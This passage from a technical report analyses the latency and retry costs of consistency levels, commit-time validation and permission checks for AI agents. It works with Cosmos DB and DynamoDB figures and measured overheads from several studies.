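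| Strongly consistent write across continents | Depends on distance | Twice the round trip between the farthest regions, plus 10 ms | A slow region can hold up the write |

The limit for a write across continents is 170 milliseconds when the round trip takes 80 milliseconds. Microsoft blocks strong consistency by default when regions are more than 8,000 kilometres apart, because writes would be too slow. Strongly consistent reads stay fast because writes normally wait for every region, much as in Attiya and Welch's algorithm with instantaneous reads.

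Session tokens add little latency or repeated work, but an agent can easily lack the right one. A client that has never written to a partition (a section of the database) has no token for it, so its reads there are only eventually consistent. An agent that reads permissions but never changes them will therefore get eventually consistent reads unless the harness passes it the user's token. Each token also covers only one partition, so a token for the conversation may not cover the settings.

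Cosmos DB also has a bounded staleness level, which limits how far one region may lag behind another. For accounts in several regions, the tightest setting is 100,000 writes or 300 seconds. The actual lag is usually much shorter, but a five-minute guarantee is of little use for a stop order.

AWS's *Using DynamoDB global tables* describes a strongly consistent mode in which both writes and strongly consistent reads wait for communication with another region, usually the nearest. The regions must all be in the United States, all in Europe or all in Asia-Pacific. The mode also lacks transactions over several records, so a service can make a write conditional on the latest version of one record, but it cannot check an approval in one record and change a ticket in another in the same step.

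DynamoDB's default mode copies writes to other regions in the background, usually within a second. AWS doesn't guarantee that delay, and writes to different parts of a table may arrive out of order.

### One fresh read per step

A linearizable read adds little latency to an agent that spends seconds on each step. Suppose a task has 50 steps of 5 seconds, or 250 seconds in total. One 80-millisecond read per step adds 4 seconds, or 1.6 per cent. If the data is in the same region and each read takes 4 milliseconds, the reads add only 0.2 seconds to the whole task.

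A fresh read can also save work. In an invented example from AWS, one agent records that 500 items are in stock, but an agent in Mumbai reads an older copy that shows zero and halts the sale. AWS argues that a half-second lag, which someone reading a web page would hardly notice, matters more for an agent because it may base several further steps on the old value.

If a record changes at random, once a minute on average, and copies lag by one second, about 1.7 per cent of local reads return an old value. If each old value forces the agent to repeat a 5-second step, the average loss is 83 milliseconds per local read, almost the same as the 80 milliseconds taken by a read that always returns the current value.

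Most of the risk of acting on an old value arises after the read. With a one-second lag and a five-second generation, the risk is 9.5 per cent. A linearizable read removes the lag but lowers the risk only to 8.0 per cent, because the value can still change while the model is generating. An agent that needs current data when it acts therefore gains much more from checking the value at the time of the action.

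### Voice agents and rapid tool loops

The figure of 1.6 per cent depends on the five-second step. A voice agent may have only half a second before a pause becomes awkward. One 80-millisecond read uses 16 per cent of that time, and three reads in a row use 48 per cent. Slow reads also matter more for a voice agent. If delays are independent, a conversation with 50 reads has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one from the slowest 1 per cent.

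The harness can hide some of this delay by running reads in parallel or starting them while the user is still speaking, but the service still has to check permissions when the agent acts. The agent can often say "I'm looking into that" while it waits, as long as it doesn't promise the action will succeed.

Tool loops cause a similar problem because many actions can follow one call to the model. Suppose a script deletes 1,000 files at 10 milliseconds each. It takes 10 seconds without checks and 90 seconds with an 80-millisecond permission check before every deletion. Moving the permissions to the same region cuts each check to 4 milliseconds and the total to 14 seconds.

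If each credential allowed 50 deletions, the script would need only 20 distant checks, which would take 11.6 seconds in total, but the script could delete up to 50 files after a revocation.

### The cost of starting again

When validation at commit fails, the agent has to start again. Suppose others write at random to the data the agent has read, at an average rate of r writes per second, and generation takes T seconds. The number of writes during generation then follows a Poisson distribution with mean rT. The check passes only if there are none, which has probability exp(−rT), so

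chance of a conflict = 1 − exp(−rT).

If every attempt has the same chance of passing, the expected number of attempts is one divided by that chance:

expected attempts = exp(rT).

At one write a minute, a 10-second generation has a 15 per cent chance of a conflict and takes 1.18 attempts on average. A 60-second generation has a 63 per cent chance and takes 2.72 attempts on average, or 163 seconds of generation. The table gives the expected attempts for other write rates.

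| Relevant writes | 10-second generation | 60-second generation | 5-minute generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 1.003 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| One a minute | 1.18 | 2.72 | 148 |
| Ten a minute | 5.29 | About 22,000 | It practically never finishes |

Because the expected time grows exponentially, retrying adds little delay when the data rarely changes but is impractical when it changes often. The harness can reduce the wasted work by stopping the model as soon as a relevant change arrives. This lowers the expected time from T × exp(rT) to (exp(rT) − 1)/r. For the 60-second generation, it falls from 163 to 103 seconds.

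Shorter operations help more. If the agent divides the same work into six 10-second steps and validates each one, the expected total is 71 seconds. But a fact from the first step may no longer be true by the last, so if the final action depends on that fact, the final check has to include it.

The formula assumes that writes arrive independently of the agent's work. Agents that start working on the same document at the same time conflict far more often than it predicts, as in Khan's edit-review test, where the anomaly appeared in every unprotected session. Settings that an administrator changes only at night would rarely conflict with daytime work.

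### What researchers have measured

Khan measured how many extra tokens conflicts used in 155 sessions with GPT-4o mini. Up to 16 agents shared a record, and between 9 and 93 per cent of operations aborted, depending on the setting. The percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the abort rate, so an abort rate of 10 per cent added roughly 11 per cent. This supports the assumption that each failed check leads to about one repeated generation. Khan chose how many agents would compete, so the results do not show how often checks fail in practice.

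Khan's other tests compared validation and locks with an unprotected system on the three workloads described earlier.

| Protection | Workload and model | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Validation at commit | Plan-execute, GPT-4o | About 8% more tokens |
| Validation at commit | Triage, GPT-4o | Within 10% of none |
| Locks | Triage, GPT-4o | 1.6 times the cost |
| Locks | Triage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 2.3 times the cost, and 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5 |
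| Locks | Plan-execute and edit-review, both models | About none |

The 8 per cent figure comes from 30 matched pairs of sessions, and the true figure could be as high as about 12.6 per cent. In that test, the program made 5 per cent of commits fail at random, so the result doesn't measure real conflicts. Locks caused substantial delays in triage because three agents had to pass work along and wait for one another.

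Work can also be lost without changing the bill. In an earlier run of edit-review, both protected systems discarded the reviewer's commit in every session. Khan still paid for the reviews because the model had already produced them, but they never reached the document.

For commit-time authorization, Santos-Grueiro measured 47 to 57 milliseconds from the first check to the completed write. The monitor added less than 1 millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy in the same atomic step. Because both programs checked authority, this difference doesn't include the time that any such check would take. A more cautious estimate counts the full 57 milliseconds as overhead, which is 1.1 per cent of a five-second step.

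Those services ran on one machine or in one cloud zone. Placing them on two machines in the same zone added 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds. An approval service on another continent would add at least one intercontinental round trip.

Some short-lived reservations also expire before the agent can use them. When 16 workers shared one client program, the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost none of the 100-millisecond reservations led to a completed write. With a separate program for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and roughly 96 per cent of the reservations did. Before shortening reservations to limit the damage after a revocation, a platform's operators should measure how long their software takes to use them.

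### Many agents and one record

When workers contend for the same state, a check that takes little work can still lead to many failed attempts. Santos-Grueiro found that only 6.25 per cent of attempts succeeded when 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, compared with 25 per cent with four workers. The first write changed the ticket's version, which invalidated every other request. Longer reservations did not help, because they could not make an old version current again.

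If each of the 16 agents needs 10 seconds of generation and they must act one after another, the last finishes after 160 seconds under either locks or validation. With locks, the agents run 16 generations in total. With validation, if all the agents that fail validation retry at once, they run 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 generations, which is 8.5 times as many.

It is better to keep generation out of the contested step. An agent can decide what to buy, then send the budget service one short instruction to subtract $20 if at least $20 remains. If that takes 5 milliseconds and ten requests arrive each second, rT is 0.05 and the expected number of attempts is 1.05. The service doesn't need the balance from when the model started generating. This works for budgets and counters, but two agents rewriting the same plan still have to take account of each other's text.

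### How much an action should validate

Each record in a check adds its rate of change to r. Suppose an agent generates for 60 seconds and validates 100 records, each of which changes once an hour. The expected number of attempts is 5.3, compared with 1.03 if it validates only two of those records. Checking everything the agent has read can therefore make a long task impractical, even if each record seldom changes.

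Omitting a record saves repeated work but lets the agent act on a change it has missed. Let N be the expected number of attempts without the record, c the cost of one generation, m the chance that a change to the record would make the action wrong, and H the resulting harm. For a record that rarely changes, adding it to the check is worthwhile if

m × H > N × c.

How often a record changes does not affect whether it is worth validating, because more frequent changes raise the chance of a retry and the chance of harm in the same proportion. If a generation costs 10 cents, N is close to 1, and one change in 100 would matter, the record is worth validating when the harm exceeds $10. An agent about to delete a database should therefore validate much more than one saving a draft.

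Tying an approval to a whole record can also cause unnecessary refusals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval applied to a particular version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the agent had not read caused four refusals for Qwen and three for each of the other four models. Tying the approval to only the relevant fields would avoid those refusals, but people can overlook a field that matters, as happened with the faulty canary.

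Every check should include the current permissions. Permissions change rarely, so they add little to r, and a refusal after a revocation is what the user wanted. For less important facts, a message to the model, as in CoAgent, may be enough.

### When the store cannot answer

How much work failing closed blocks depends on how often the store is down. AWS designs a DynamoDB table in one region for 99.99 per cent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. The target for a table in several regions is 99.999 per cent, or about five minutes. If an action needs three services that each reach 99.99 per cent and fail at different times, it is unavailable for 2.6 hours a year.

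Suppose the agents on a platform do work worth $100 an hour. Stopping them for 53 minutes a year costs about $88. Failing closed is then cheaper if continuing on old permissions would cause a wrongful deletion costing $10,000 more than once in about 114 years. The calculation changes if a halt is dangerous or leaves a task half finished. These availability figures are also design targets, and one outage of several hours can do more damage than many short ones. Santos-Grueiro did not test an outage of the services that supply approvals and other evidence.

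Even in DynamoDB's strongly consistent multi-region mode, a region cut off from the other two serves only eventually consistent reads. Agents there must stop if they need a current permission. A user there also cannot record a revocation, while agents in the other two regions can carry on. The user's application therefore needs a way to send stop orders through another region.

Cosmos DB can exclude an unresponsive region from a strongly consistent account that has three or more regions. Writes then continue in the other regions, and the excluded region serves no reads until it has caught up. Agents that depend on that region lose access, but they cannot read outdated permissions from it.

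Weaker consistency keeps more agents working during an outage, but it can lose confirmed writes. Microsoft warns that if a whole region fails, multi-region Cosmos DB accounts can lose up to 15 minutes of recent updates at session consistency or weaker, but none under strong consistency. At the weaker levels, a revocation confirmed ten minutes before the failure could be lost, leaving the old permission in force until someone notices and revokes it again.
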